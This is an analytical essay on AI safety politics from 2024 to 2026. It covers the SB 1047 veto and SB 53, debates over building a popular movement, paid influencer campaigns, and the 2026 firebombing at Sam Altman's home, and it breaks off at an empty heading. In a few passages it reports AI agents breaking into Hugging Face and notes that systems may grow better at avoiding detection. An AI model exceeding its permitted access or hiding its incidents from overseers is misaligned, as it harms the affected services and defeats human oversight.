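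In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, published six days after Vance's speech, Anton Leicht argued that politics had changed so much that the 2023 approach to safety policy was obsolete. He also warned against simply renaming the field "AI security" to please Republicans. In his example, an expert called Paul, head of AI security, asks Congress for the same limits on open models that Saul, head of AI safety, used to ask for. People soon notice the resemblance and ask what has changed, and Paul needs a better answer than that the new name appeals to Republicans.

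One reader of Leicht's article compared the situation to the American debate over a nuclear test ban in the 1950s. Scientists who favoured a ban relied on their expertise, but equally qualified scientists contradicted them, and the public came to see scientists as less objective. The dispute between Hinton and Bengio on one side and Li and Ng on the other could have had the same effect, though no survey seems to have measured it.

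SB 1047 can explain only a little of this change. The Republican Party had already promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI in its July 2024 platform, while the bill was still in the Assembly. The party objected there that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and did not mention extinction. Some opponents did connect the order with fears of extinction. Ball, for example, treated its reporting thresholds as a product of "doomer" thinking. But a new administration that wanted fewer rules for business would probably have cancelled the order whatever fears had motivated it.

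Leicht was right about the White House in 2025 but less so about the states, where two safety laws passed that year. Even in Washington the change seems not to have been permanent, since lawmakers sought out Nate Soares in September 2026.

### Framing or cost

The best evidence that the catastrophic framing did damage comes from the House Democrats. They wanted to regulate AI and, unlike investors, had no professional stake in AI start-ups, yet they objected to the dangers the bill focused on. Newsom's other decisions also support this view. He told the legislature that he had signed over a dozen AI bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous month. However, most of those laws demanded much less of the leading developers, so they do not show that a costly bill about deepfakes or discrimination would have passed.

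The timing of the opposition suggests that the framing was not its main cause. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly's privacy committee approved it by 8 to 0 with an analysis that mentioned extinction in its first lines. Resistance in the legislature grew after companies and investors organised against the bill. Anthropic's change of position after the amendments suggests that some of the opposition was about cost.

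Many opponents would also have fought a bill about present harms. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball worried that the bill's supporters would now join unions and technology critics to demand rules for particular uses of AI, which he thought would overwhelm the economy with paperwork. Lofgren herself cited Meta's decision not to release some models in Europe, where the rules are based much less on fear of extinction. In 2025 the industry's allies in Congress proposed a moratorium on nearly all state AI laws, but the Senate voted it down.

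The laws that followed offer a closer comparison. When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li and two other experts would help California develop better rules. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which, according to his office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, put the group's recommendations into law. SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, protects whistleblowers and sets up a public computing cluster. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed in its analysis that the bill, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to be able to shut a model down. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

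| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety protocols | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut models down | Compulsory | Not compulsory |
| Yearly outside audits | Compulsory | Not compulsory |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |

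SB 53 still addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, and it covers AI systems that escape their developers' control. Newsom signed this second bill, from the same senator, after the most demanding duties in SB 1047 had been dropped. This suggests that he vetoed SB 1047 because of the burden it imposed rather than how it framed the danger. The comparison is imperfect, because by the time of SB 53 he could also point to a report by experts he had chosen.

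New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. In June 2025, legislators passed a version that prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after negotiating changes that dropped the prohibition and brought it closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, it still addressed severe harm from the most advanced models.

Polls are less help in choosing between the two explanations. A poll for the Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill, found that 77% of Californians supported making companies test AI models for safety risks, according to the encyclopedia article on the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent, commissioned its own poll, in which 28% supported SB 1047 and 46% opposed it. The Chamber's question first told people that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines,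 while the Center's question described a benefit and no drawback, so each side got roughly the answer its wording encouraged. The 77% figure does suggest that the idea of safety rules didn't put the public off. It doesn't show that many voters would have punished Newsom for the veto, because people can support a policy without caring enough about it to change their vote.

Supporters claim the defeat was worthwhile. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said that the debate had "dramatically advanced" AI safety and had forced the major laboratories to be specific about the protections they could offer. The expert group is some evidence for this, because Newsom would have had less reason to convene it without a veto to explain. But Lofgren and Eshoo had already endorsed public reporting, whistleblower protection and CalCompute in August 2024, and these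 became the core of SB 53. A bill with only those parts might have passed a year earlier and met less opposition.

A narrower bill might still have provoked the AI safety movement's most determined opponents. Andreessen Horowitz later helped fund an AI super PAC that chose the RAISE Act's author as its first target, even though his bill was narrower than SB 1047.

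## The case against building a popular movement, 2025–2026

After the veto of SB 1047 and the change of administration in Washington, more people in AI safety came to think that politicians would act only if voters pushed them. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers which argues that AI smarter than humans at everything would end life on Earth. PauseAI had just drawn national headlines in Britain with a campaign against Google DeepMind. MATS, a programme that trains people for careers in AI safety, had begun steering young people into building a movement.

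Two weeks before the book appeared, Leicht advised the field to stop trying to build a popular movement. He wants AI safety policy to succeed, but he expected such a movement to hold on to outdated demands and then be taken over by people with stronger grievances. He also thought it would make real public support look manufactured, and that experts would be blamed for its excesses.

### The book and its readers

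Yudkowsky presented the book almost as a last resort. "We tried a whole lot of things besides writing a book," he told ABC News (Good Morning America, *New book claims superintelligent AI development is racing toward global catastrophe*, 2025). The book was on the New York Times bestseller list by the time Yascha Mounk interviewed Soares about it.

Reviewers first asked whether the book was right. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls it an extreme proposal to outlaw promising progress and says it offers "a daisy chain of thought experiments" instead of extraordinary evidence. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argues that when a book predicts everyone's death, the only question that matters is whether the prediction is correct. Campaigners also need to know whether the book makes good laws more likely, since even a correct book could make them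 less likely.

Some people who want stricter AI policy feared that it would. Leicht, writing before the book went on sale, took its title as an early sign of how crude the movement's message would have to be, since a slogan for millions of people leaves little room for clever policy. In April 2026, Transformer published a different complaint from the same side, suggesting that people who worry about extinction had sounded the alarm before they had a broad coalition that could turn fear and anger into political action.

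The title did not put off everyone who disagreed with it. On the book's website, the page *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* quotes praise from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force officer who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Shanahan doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction, but he thinks the proposals for global guardrails deserve serious consideration. Authors choose which endorsements to print, so this one shows that such readers exist but not how common they are.

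The best evidence in the book's favour is thezvi's report that it persuaded Representative Greg Casar of the danger. In early September 2026, Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to regulate AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes the bill as a permanent ban on superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Few bills have come closer to what MIRI wants. But the report about Casar is second-hand, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face less than two months before the announcement, so the book was probably not the only influence on him.

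Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up the book at a congressional hearing and recommended it. His office also quotes the title in its announcement of a bill on AI research and threat assessment, which he developed in consultation with Soares. Sherman had already warned of superintelligence in a 2007 speech, so the book helped him argue for a view he already held. In the same announcement, his office calls any future pause in AI development unlikely. He adopted the book's warning without its main demand, which is the kind of compromise MIRI had hoped to avoid.

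Both cases support writing a book for the public, but they are weaker evidence for building a movement, because neither man needed to hear the message from voters. Casar apparently read the book and changed his mind, and Sherman already agreed with much of it.

### Demands that have to change

Leicht argues that people join a movement because of a vague idea and a specific demand, and judge its success by whether that demand is met. If the leaders ask for something else, members may feel betrayed and the movement may split. In AI policy, though, the useful demand keeps changing, because it depends on how good Chinese models are, how companies divide their computing power between training and running models, and which stage of training adds the most capability. A movement founded on a pause at the level of GPT-4, or on rules for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, would have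 had an unworkable demand by 2025. Meanwhile, safety groups had settled for transparency rules and whistleblower protection, which are too modest to draw people to protests.

His example of a movement that did well with one fixed demand is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It united people with very different complaints, but their unity did not carry over to other causes, and UKIP, the party most closely associated with leaving, won few votes in the years after the referendum. A commenter on his article disagreed, pointing out that less than a decade later much the same coalition had reassembled under the same leader, who argued that elites had thwarted Brexit. The commenter concluded that movements can change their demands easily as long as they can blame somebody for the failure of the old ones, but did not find this reassuring, because demands that grow in this way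 rarely make good policy.

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, had answered the same objection in 2023. In her view, campaigners tell politicians what the public wants a law to achieve and leave the drafting to legislatures and specialists. She proposed a global, indefinite pause on the most advanced models because the demand is short and hard to misread, and because a pause would address job losses and misinformation as well as extinction. Above all, it would shift the burden of proof from campaigners, who now have to show that AGI might be dangerous, to companies, which would have to show that a system was safe before they built it. She thought the demand could help even if it failed, since licensing and compulsory monitoring look moderate beside a pause.

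Leicht replies that a legislator supports a bill because she expects the movement's voters to reward her for it. If the movement asks only for safety in general, she can claim the reward for almost any AI law, including one that does nothing about the most dangerous systems. So although a broad demand is less likely to go out of date, it is easier to satisfy with a weak law. Elmore chose to demand a pause partly because it is harder to fake than "regulate AI", but a politician who cannot deliver a pause may still offer a weaker measure.

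The main demand has changed since the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023. By September 2026, at the institute's conference in Washington, Sanders and Casar were calling for a ban on superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, their bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Unlike a limit of 10^25 operations, this definition contains no number that better training methods could make obsolete. But somebody has to decide when a system meets it, and companies would contest the decision.

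Nobody seems to have treated the new demand as a betrayal of the old one. That counts only a little against Leicht, whose objection is about movements with a mass membership. This movement did not yet have one, and few people had joined anything in 2023 that could betray them. Transformer estimated that a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In 2025, it reported that Elmore herself had said PauseAI's protests are often very small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

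### Progress that nobody can see

Changing course is easier when everyone can see whether the cause is advancing. Leicht compares AI with road safety, where campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could see from road deaths what was working. No such figure exists for the risk of extinction, so leaders who want to drop a demand cannot point to anything that would convince the members. Some apparent victories may even do harm. If public pressure stops a company from releasing its strongest models, the company may go on using them internally, where outsiders know less about them.

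The incidents of 2026 have supplied a rough substitute. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents that autumn, senators already knew the details of the Hugging Face break-in and several other cases, according to an observer whose account thezvi reprints. A movement could count such incidents as road safety campaigners count deaths, but the count would be hard to interpret. California's SB 53 requires companies to report the most critical incidents, so the number may rise because the law works. It may also fall because systems have become better at avoiding detection. A fall in break-ins would not necessarily mean that the risk of extinction had fallen.

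*Where is the AI safety movement?*, written for Waging Nonviolence by a researcher at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, lists what movements need: shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, money and networks, and a political system that is open to change. In 2025 the AI safety movement was short of nearly all of these. People liked their chatbots, there had been no disaster, and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings had made the news but had not produced a leader. According to the article, triggering events also mostly amplify movements that already exist, as the Chernobyl disaster did for opponents of nuclear power.

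If that is right, waiting has a drawback that Leicht's argument leaves out. Nobody can build an organisation in the week after a disaster, so people who want to use the public attention it brings have to prepare beforehand, when their demands still look premature. Casar's case fits this pattern if thezvi is right about the book. But the preparation in his case was a book and some meetings, and Leicht doesn't object to persuading legislators.

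### Stronger grievances

Most supporters of AI regulation are not worried about extinction, so Leicht expects any successful movement to recruit people through their fears about jobs, the environment, inequality and large technology companies. Politicians can turn these fears into demands more easily than the fear of losing control of AI, so these causes would gradually take over the movement. He expects the populist mood of the 2028 presidential election to make this worse. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety in 2021, told Transformer that an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the problem. He gave the example of the dispute over how much water data centres use.

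Supporters of a broad movement accept that most people would join it for reasons other than extinction risk. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will pass AI laws in any case, that the constituencies that organise will shape them, and that safety groups' concerns will be left out if those groups stay away from politics. John Sherman, a former television producer who now explains extinction risk to general audiences, wants to seek out everyone worried about children or data centres. He says extinction is his main concern, but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination".

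Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote Social Change Lab's report on AI, is more cautious about whether such an alliance would hold. She told Transformer that the climate movement can contain many tactics and disagreements because everyone in it wants to limit global warming. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of data centres and researchers who fear superintelligence have no comparable shared goal. She thinks they might find one if they met regularly.

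McCoy calls the fears about jobs, surveillance and data centres symptoms. He thinks the underlying problem is a set of unaccountable billionaires who want to concentrate power in their companies, and that people who fear extinction have been fighting this problem all along. That is only partly true, because a government laboratory could build superintelligence without enriching any billionaire. This would solve the problem McCoy describes without reducing the danger of extinction. People who fear extinction and people with the other fears agree about whom to oppose today, but they might disagree about a publicly owned AI company.

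The best test so far is the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute held in Washington in September 2026. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists the scheduled speakers, including Sanders, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the right-wing media executive Steve Bannon and the president of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions. According to The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Sanders also used his speech to promote other causes, such as a moratorium on data centres and a fund that would distribute the wealth of AI companies and give the public a role in managing them. Representative Lori Trahan asked for "a long sequence of small correct decisions", starting with a modest bill of her own.

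Sanders also called for a complete ban on superintelligence, and the audience applauded Casar's version vigorously. The announcement of their bill joins the two grievances in one phrase, promising to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. So by September 2026 the populists had taken up the safety movement's most extreme demand, which is nearly the opposite of what Leicht predicted. But the assembly followed a week of dire warnings from inside the industry, when concern about extinction was bound to be popular. Capture would be more likely after a year without an incident, when jobs and electricity bills were still in the news. The New Republic also found it unclear how the enthusiasm would turn into action.

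### The moratorium vote and the problem of organised support

Leicht's most original argument is that organisers can spoil existing public support. His example is a rare success from 2025, when 99 senators voted to remove the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht gives much of the credit to popular opposition, which reached the Senate through Bannon and Blackburn. Senators believed that this opposition came from ordinary people, and the moratorium's backers had no good answer to it. If AI safety groups had spent the previous months organising the populist right, the moratorium's supporters could have pointed to the organisers and told senators to ignore it.

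Some advocates of a movement had told him that this doesn't matter, because a vote counts the same whoever inspired it. He thinks they misunderstand how politicians use such signals. A senator cares about 5,000 voters who oppose AI mainly as a sign that many others feel the same way, and people an organisation has recruited and placed are a poorer sign of that.

Some invented numbers show how large the loss could be. Suppose a senator thinks it equally likely that voters at large care about a bill and that they don't. She puts the probability of a wave of calls at 60% if they care and 10% if they don't. When the calls come, her belief that voters care rises from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. Now suppose she learns that a campaign had a 50% chance of producing such a wave by itself, whether or not voters cared. The probability of a wave is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% if voters care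 and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% if they don't, so her belief rises only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.55), or about 59%. Every caller may be sincere, but the calls are now much weaker evidence that other voters care.

The calculation also suggests a remedy, which is to use a signal that campaigners cannot produce on demand, such as a poll of randomly selected voters with fair questions. A campaign can change the result of such a poll only by changing what people think, and then the support is real. Such polls already looked favourable before anyone had built a movement. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found in 2025 that 72% of the British public would feel more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it, up from 62% two years earlier, as Transformer reports. But polls are a poor measure of how many people would change their vote because of AI, and politicians look to calls and protests partly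 to find that out.

The moratorium vote is less clear evidence than Leicht suggests. The 99 senators who voted the same way probably had several reasons, and some may have joined a majority that was going to win anyway. Organisers were also involved in the opposition. Leicht concedes in a footnote that PauseAI took part, and explains that nobody used this to discredit the opposition because Bannon's contribution was so much larger. But Bannon has his own media operation and agenda, so senators evidently did not require public anger to arise without leaders. They may instead have cared whether the leaders represented the callers or had hired them.

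Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching who funded safety groups, and readily dismissed advice they could link to the main donors. He fears they will extend this suspicion to the public. The Pro-Human Assembly gave them an opportunity by putting Bannon and Blackburn, his two examples of authentic opposition, on an AI safety organisation's programme. The New Republic's reporter knew who the host was and still saw "a real hunger to take on AI oligarchs", but officials looking for a reason to ignore the public may doubt that the hunger is genuine.

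### Who is entitled to start a movement

The angriest reply to Leicht came from a commenter on his own article who had come to AI safety from outside the field. He asked how anyone could deny him a say about a danger to his children. He wrote that a small group in San Francisco had no right to decide who talked about the risk, and that no mass movement had ever succeeded without the masses. He added that people believe their neighbours far more than they believe experts, so protecting experts' reputations would achieve nothing.

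Leicht answered that he did not object to people taking part in the debate, only to organisations that plan and incubate their participation. He argued that if the public cares as much as the commenter believes, nobody needs to build a movement, and that a movement somebody has to build probably shouldn't be built.

This leaves out most successful movements, which had both real supporters and people who planned and paid for the campaign. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery. According to Transformer, a small number of former slaves, parliamentarians, lawyers and religious leaders began that campaign and combined lobbying with appeals to the public. Their committee helped to arouse public feeling against slavery, but nobody would call that feeling fake. The example is less encouraging about speed. The committee dates from 1787 and Parliament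 abolished the slave trade in 1807, and many AI safety campaigners think they have less than twenty years.

The democratic objection does not answer Leicht's claim about consequences, because people can have a right to start a movement that makes their goal harder to reach. But the objection does weaken his advice, because a field that asks the public to stay quiet for strategic reasons will find it hard to claim later that it speaks for the public. Leicht has since acknowledged the difficulty, telling Transformer that there is "a huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else and that he has no solution to it.

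### Paid creators

Astroturfing means presenting paid or centrally organised support as spontaneous, so the charge depends on concealment as well as money. AI safety groups did pay for videos in 2026. Besides the paid video that drew 1.6 million views, ControlAI sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's popular science series on YouTube, and that episode drew 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

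Other groups paid for training or production. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in the San Francisco area, supported about a dozen experienced creators whose earlier subjects included romance novels and climate change. It required them to devote 60% of the content they made during it to AI's impact on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects since the previous year and said on its application form that it planned to spend $100,000 a month.

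The organisations did not hide any of this from the press. ControlAI talked openly about its partnerships, and the institute published its budget on its website. Green told the newspaper that he wanted to expose viewers to a variety of views, and that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". ControlAI had paid for access to his audience, evidently without requiring him to agree with it. It is less clear what viewers knew. The Philadelphia Inquirer does not describe how the videos were labelled, and someone who came across a fellow's video on TikTok would have had no reason to suspect a 60% rule.

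Critics used the payments much as Leicht had predicted. Transformer quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called such efforts "propaganda" and blamed "unaccountable dark money". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI, which implies that the public would like AI more if nobody had paid to frighten them. Leicht had warned about this shift from suspecting the organisers to suspecting the public.

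Opponents of the AI industry were also suspicious. The blog fromjason attacks Green for an hour-long video promoting Yudkowsky's book, and describes warnings of doom as a strategy to kill open-source AI and leave the technology to a few billionaires. Green says the interviews on his personal channel, including one with an author of the book, were unsponsored. But a viewer who has heard about the sponsored SciShow episode cannot easily tell which of his other videos are independent, and may come to doubt all of them.

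The industry did the same thing less openly. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported in October that the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, had launched an offshoot called Build American AI. The offshoot planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal AI rules in place of state ones. By April 2026 it also had an influencer campaign. *The Influence Machine*, which draws on a WIRED investigation, describes how a marketing agency offered lifestyle creators $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI. Viewers would not learn who had paid for the videos. The agency supplied sample scripts, one of which ended with "I'm Team USA!!!", and looked for women with left-leaning audiences.

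Some creators refused because they disliked the emphasis on China or did not want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages, according to International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. The campaign fits the definition of astroturfing much better than ControlAI's does. A mother who recites a script about American leadership in AI is presenting a client's opinion as her own, while Green said publicly that he doubted his sponsor's central claim. This difference may not protect the safety groups much, because viewers who learn that both sides pay influencers may stop believing any of them. That would do more harm to the side that needs to change people's minds than to the side that is content with things as they are.

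It is harder to say whether the payments hurt safety groups' standing with politicians. If Leicht is right, officials should have begun to discount public concern about AI once the sponsorships became known in the spring of 2026. But by that September, senators and representatives were asking for more meetings. Trump did dismiss calls for restraint in his speech to the United Nations, but his stated reason was that he would not "stifle growth", and he did not complain about organisers. These are poor tests of Leicht's claim, because incidents that would have alarmed Congress anyway came between the sponsorships and the meetings. They do suggest that a frightening event can outweigh suspicion about who is paying for the videos.

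### Blame for the moderates, and Leicht's alternative

Leicht's last objection is that a popular movement could damage the reputation of experts who have nothing to do with it. Few people outside the field know much about AI safety, so whatever they see of it first will shape their opinion, and protests are more visible than research. He notes that the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor, had already badly damaged the field's reputation. Opponents would blame policy organisations for every mistake by protesters, and could easily show a connection by pointing to shared donors. Research on other causes suggests that radicals can help moderates whom the public sees as clearly separate, but Leicht doubts that groups with the same funders could achieve this.

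Elmore had heard this fear many times by 2023, most often as a worry that AI companies would stop cooperating with the whole field. She had worked on animal welfare, where nobody seemed to share it. The meat producer Tyson Foods invested in a start-up that grew meat without slaughter while activists from another group were campaigning against Tyson. She argued that as more people form their own opinions about AI, any one group's behaviour should affect the reputation of the others less. The comparison is imperfect, because everyone can tell a start-up from a protest group, whereas the AI industry's super PACs call nearly everyone in AI safety a doomer.

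The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips appeared in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the labs down. According to Transformer, Sherman regretted the words and said he had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the race down. The center could dismiss an employee, but it would have had no such power over a volunteer in a movement it had helped to start.

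Leicht recommends that donors and policy organisations keep their distance from movement-building and not exploit the publicity around books and protests. He prefers narrow groups that each represent a real constituency on its own issue. His model is Encode, which has combined its standing as a youth organisation with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. Workers could organise around automation, and artists around copyright. Such groups would be harder to capture because their purpose is specific, and nobody would blame an AI safety institute for what an artists' association did. They could still support a safety bill when one came up.

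This differs less from the broad coalition than it seems to, because McCoy and John Sherman also want to start from jobs and children. The main difference is whether the groups then join a movement with AI safety at its centre. Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, two organisers from Republican politics, are trying something in between. Shapira interviews them in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?* about their work to bring conservatives, parents and religious leaders into the fight against AI catastrophe. He doubts that modest laws and protests against data centres will lead to action soon enough. They answer that these laws and protests build the coalition that can later regulate superintelligence.

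Encode's record shows that narrow groups may not stay separate for long. Under its earlier name, Encode Justice, it sponsored SB 1047 with the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, and opponents still dismissed the bill's supporters as a network of effective altruists. If donors who fear extinction quietly fund a parents' group to campaign about chatbots, critics who find out will have a stronger case for calling it astroturf than they have against ControlAI, whose name makes its purpose plain.

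## Attacks on AI companies and the effect of radical groups

Leicht warned that experts would take the blame for extreme activists. Less than three months later, on 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay indoors because of an alleged threat by a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI. In April 2026 a man attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and prosecutors say he had written about humanity's extinction.

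### The lockdown of November 2025

Stop AI wants a permanent global ban on superintelligence and uses nonviolent civil disobedience. According to its statement, reposted on a forum with WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a co-founder assaulted another member who had refused him access to money, and renounced nonviolence, earlier in the week of the lockdown. The group says it expelled him, told the police it was worried about the safety of AI developers, and alerted security staff at the major companies.

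*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on the Friday, callers told police he was threatening to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". OpenAI warned its staff, though a senior member of its security team later wrote that there was no sign of an active threat. Stop AI did not know of any specific threat either. The man disappeared and was still missing in mid-April 2026. The public record therefore includes a reported threat and an alleged assault inside the group, but no attack on OpenAI.

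Critics connect the case with warnings of extinction mainly because of his earlier statements. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reports that he thought almost anything he did was justifiable because he believed OpenAI would "kill everyone and every living thing on earth".

### The attack of April 2026

Early on 10 April 2026, an attacker threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Authorities allege that less than an hour later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt at either place.

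California prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, among other offences. The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), and he also faces federal charges. On 5 May, he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, the Associated Press (2026) reported. His public defender called the case "a property crime, at best" in KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*.

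She later said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of ordinary prosecution, but that the defence was not pursuing it. At that hearing, on 8 July, a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August, so no court had yet tested the evidence. Police also searched for a woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026), but this does not establish that anyone else was involved.

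Officials say he was carrying a document that referred to humanity's "impending extinction", threatened Altman and other AI executives, and argued that someone who urges others to kill must "lead by example". In an interview before the attack, he told a reporter for the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI would probably end the human race.

He had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. On 3 December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, but acknowledged that one had been flagged as "ambiguous". He also joined Stop AI's online forum, where he asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" According to Stop AI, he received a firm yes and stopped posting several months before the attack.

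PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. So did the Future of Life Institute, whose president, Anthony Aguirre, rejected "violence and intimidation of any kind". PauseAI US also makes its volunteers sign a promise to remain nonviolent and obey the law, and it turns away protest signs with images such as blood.

### Apocalyptic language

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blames the groups' message rather than their rules. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Holly Elmore of PauseAI US urges activists to grasp how little time may be left. Weiss-Blatt accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence.

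*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) suggests that apocalyptic rhetoric might lead to violence because people who think the world is about to end tolerate more risk and may decide that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. The paper compares this with the Islamic State's use of prophecy and with the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, who killed people with bombs because he thought industrial society was a disaster. It also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group that grew out of an online community concerned with AI and has been linked to six deaths. But the dead included a landlord and a border agent, so fear of AI can only partly explain that case.

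Belief that the end is near is too common to explain violence by itself. Abrams mentions a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans, which would be about 100 million adults, thought they were living in the end times. Almost none of them attack anyone. Unlike most prophecies, warnings about AI blame a few companies with well-known chief executives and imply that people could still prevent the disaster. Transformer compares a radicalised reader's reasoning to the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person and saves many.

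A warning can lead to violence even if it is harmless to nearly everyone who hears it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message reaches 10 million people and gives each a one-in-five-million chance of committing an attack they would not otherwise have committed. The expected result is two attacks. An experiment with 10,000 participants would almost certainly find none, and researchers could not ethically run it. The experiments on messages about extinction are therefore not evidence that such messages won't lead to violence.

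The usual defence is that giving a sincere estimate of a danger is not incitement. That is correct in American law, under which speech is incitement only if the speaker means to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. However, Weiss-Blatt argues that the violence was foreseeable, not that Elmore incited it. People can be partly responsible for foreseeable harm they did not intend. An engineer who thinks a bridge may collapse should still say so, even if a frightened driver might then assault the mayor, but should take some care over how to say it.

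A better defence is that a high estimate of the danger does not justify violence. Someone who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone has a reason to stop it, but attacking one executive would leave his company and its competitors in business and probably make governments less willing to listen. Campaigners can explain this without lowering their estimate of the danger. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, took roughly this position in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). He thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community, but said that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme action, so preventing radicalisation must be "an active, ongoing effort".

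Industry leaders use much the same language. Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and Elon Musk has called it a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that "doomers" should look at what they had "helped incite". Other users replied that AI executives had also predicted disaster. The executives' use of this language makes it hard to blame campaigners alone, but it doesn't make the language safe. Abrams puts much of the responsibility on the executives.

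Altman was less accusatory than Krishnan. In a blog post quoted by SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026), he wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", though he seems to have meant a magazine article about him. He called fear of AI justified, said that much criticism of the industry came from sincere concern, and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

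Abrams wants a debate based on "facts and not fear". That is useful advice about tone, but someone who sincerely puts the chance of extinction at 20% cannot say so without frightening some people. They have more control over other parts of their message, such as whether they present particular executives as murderers or suggest that lawful methods have failed.

The psychiatric evidence complicates both positions. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, he might have become violent over some other cause, and warnings about AI may have done more to determine his target than to make him violent. But Weiss-Blatt's objection is specifically about vulnerable people, so a diagnosis does not answer it.

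Other AI-related violence had little to do with fears of extinction. Days before the attack on Altman, somebody fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". A group at Princeton University counted at least six cases in a year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres. Residents mostly object to data centres because of electricity bills and noise. A campaign that talked about everyday grievances instead of extinction would not necessarily attract fewer violent people.

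### Recruiting or restraining

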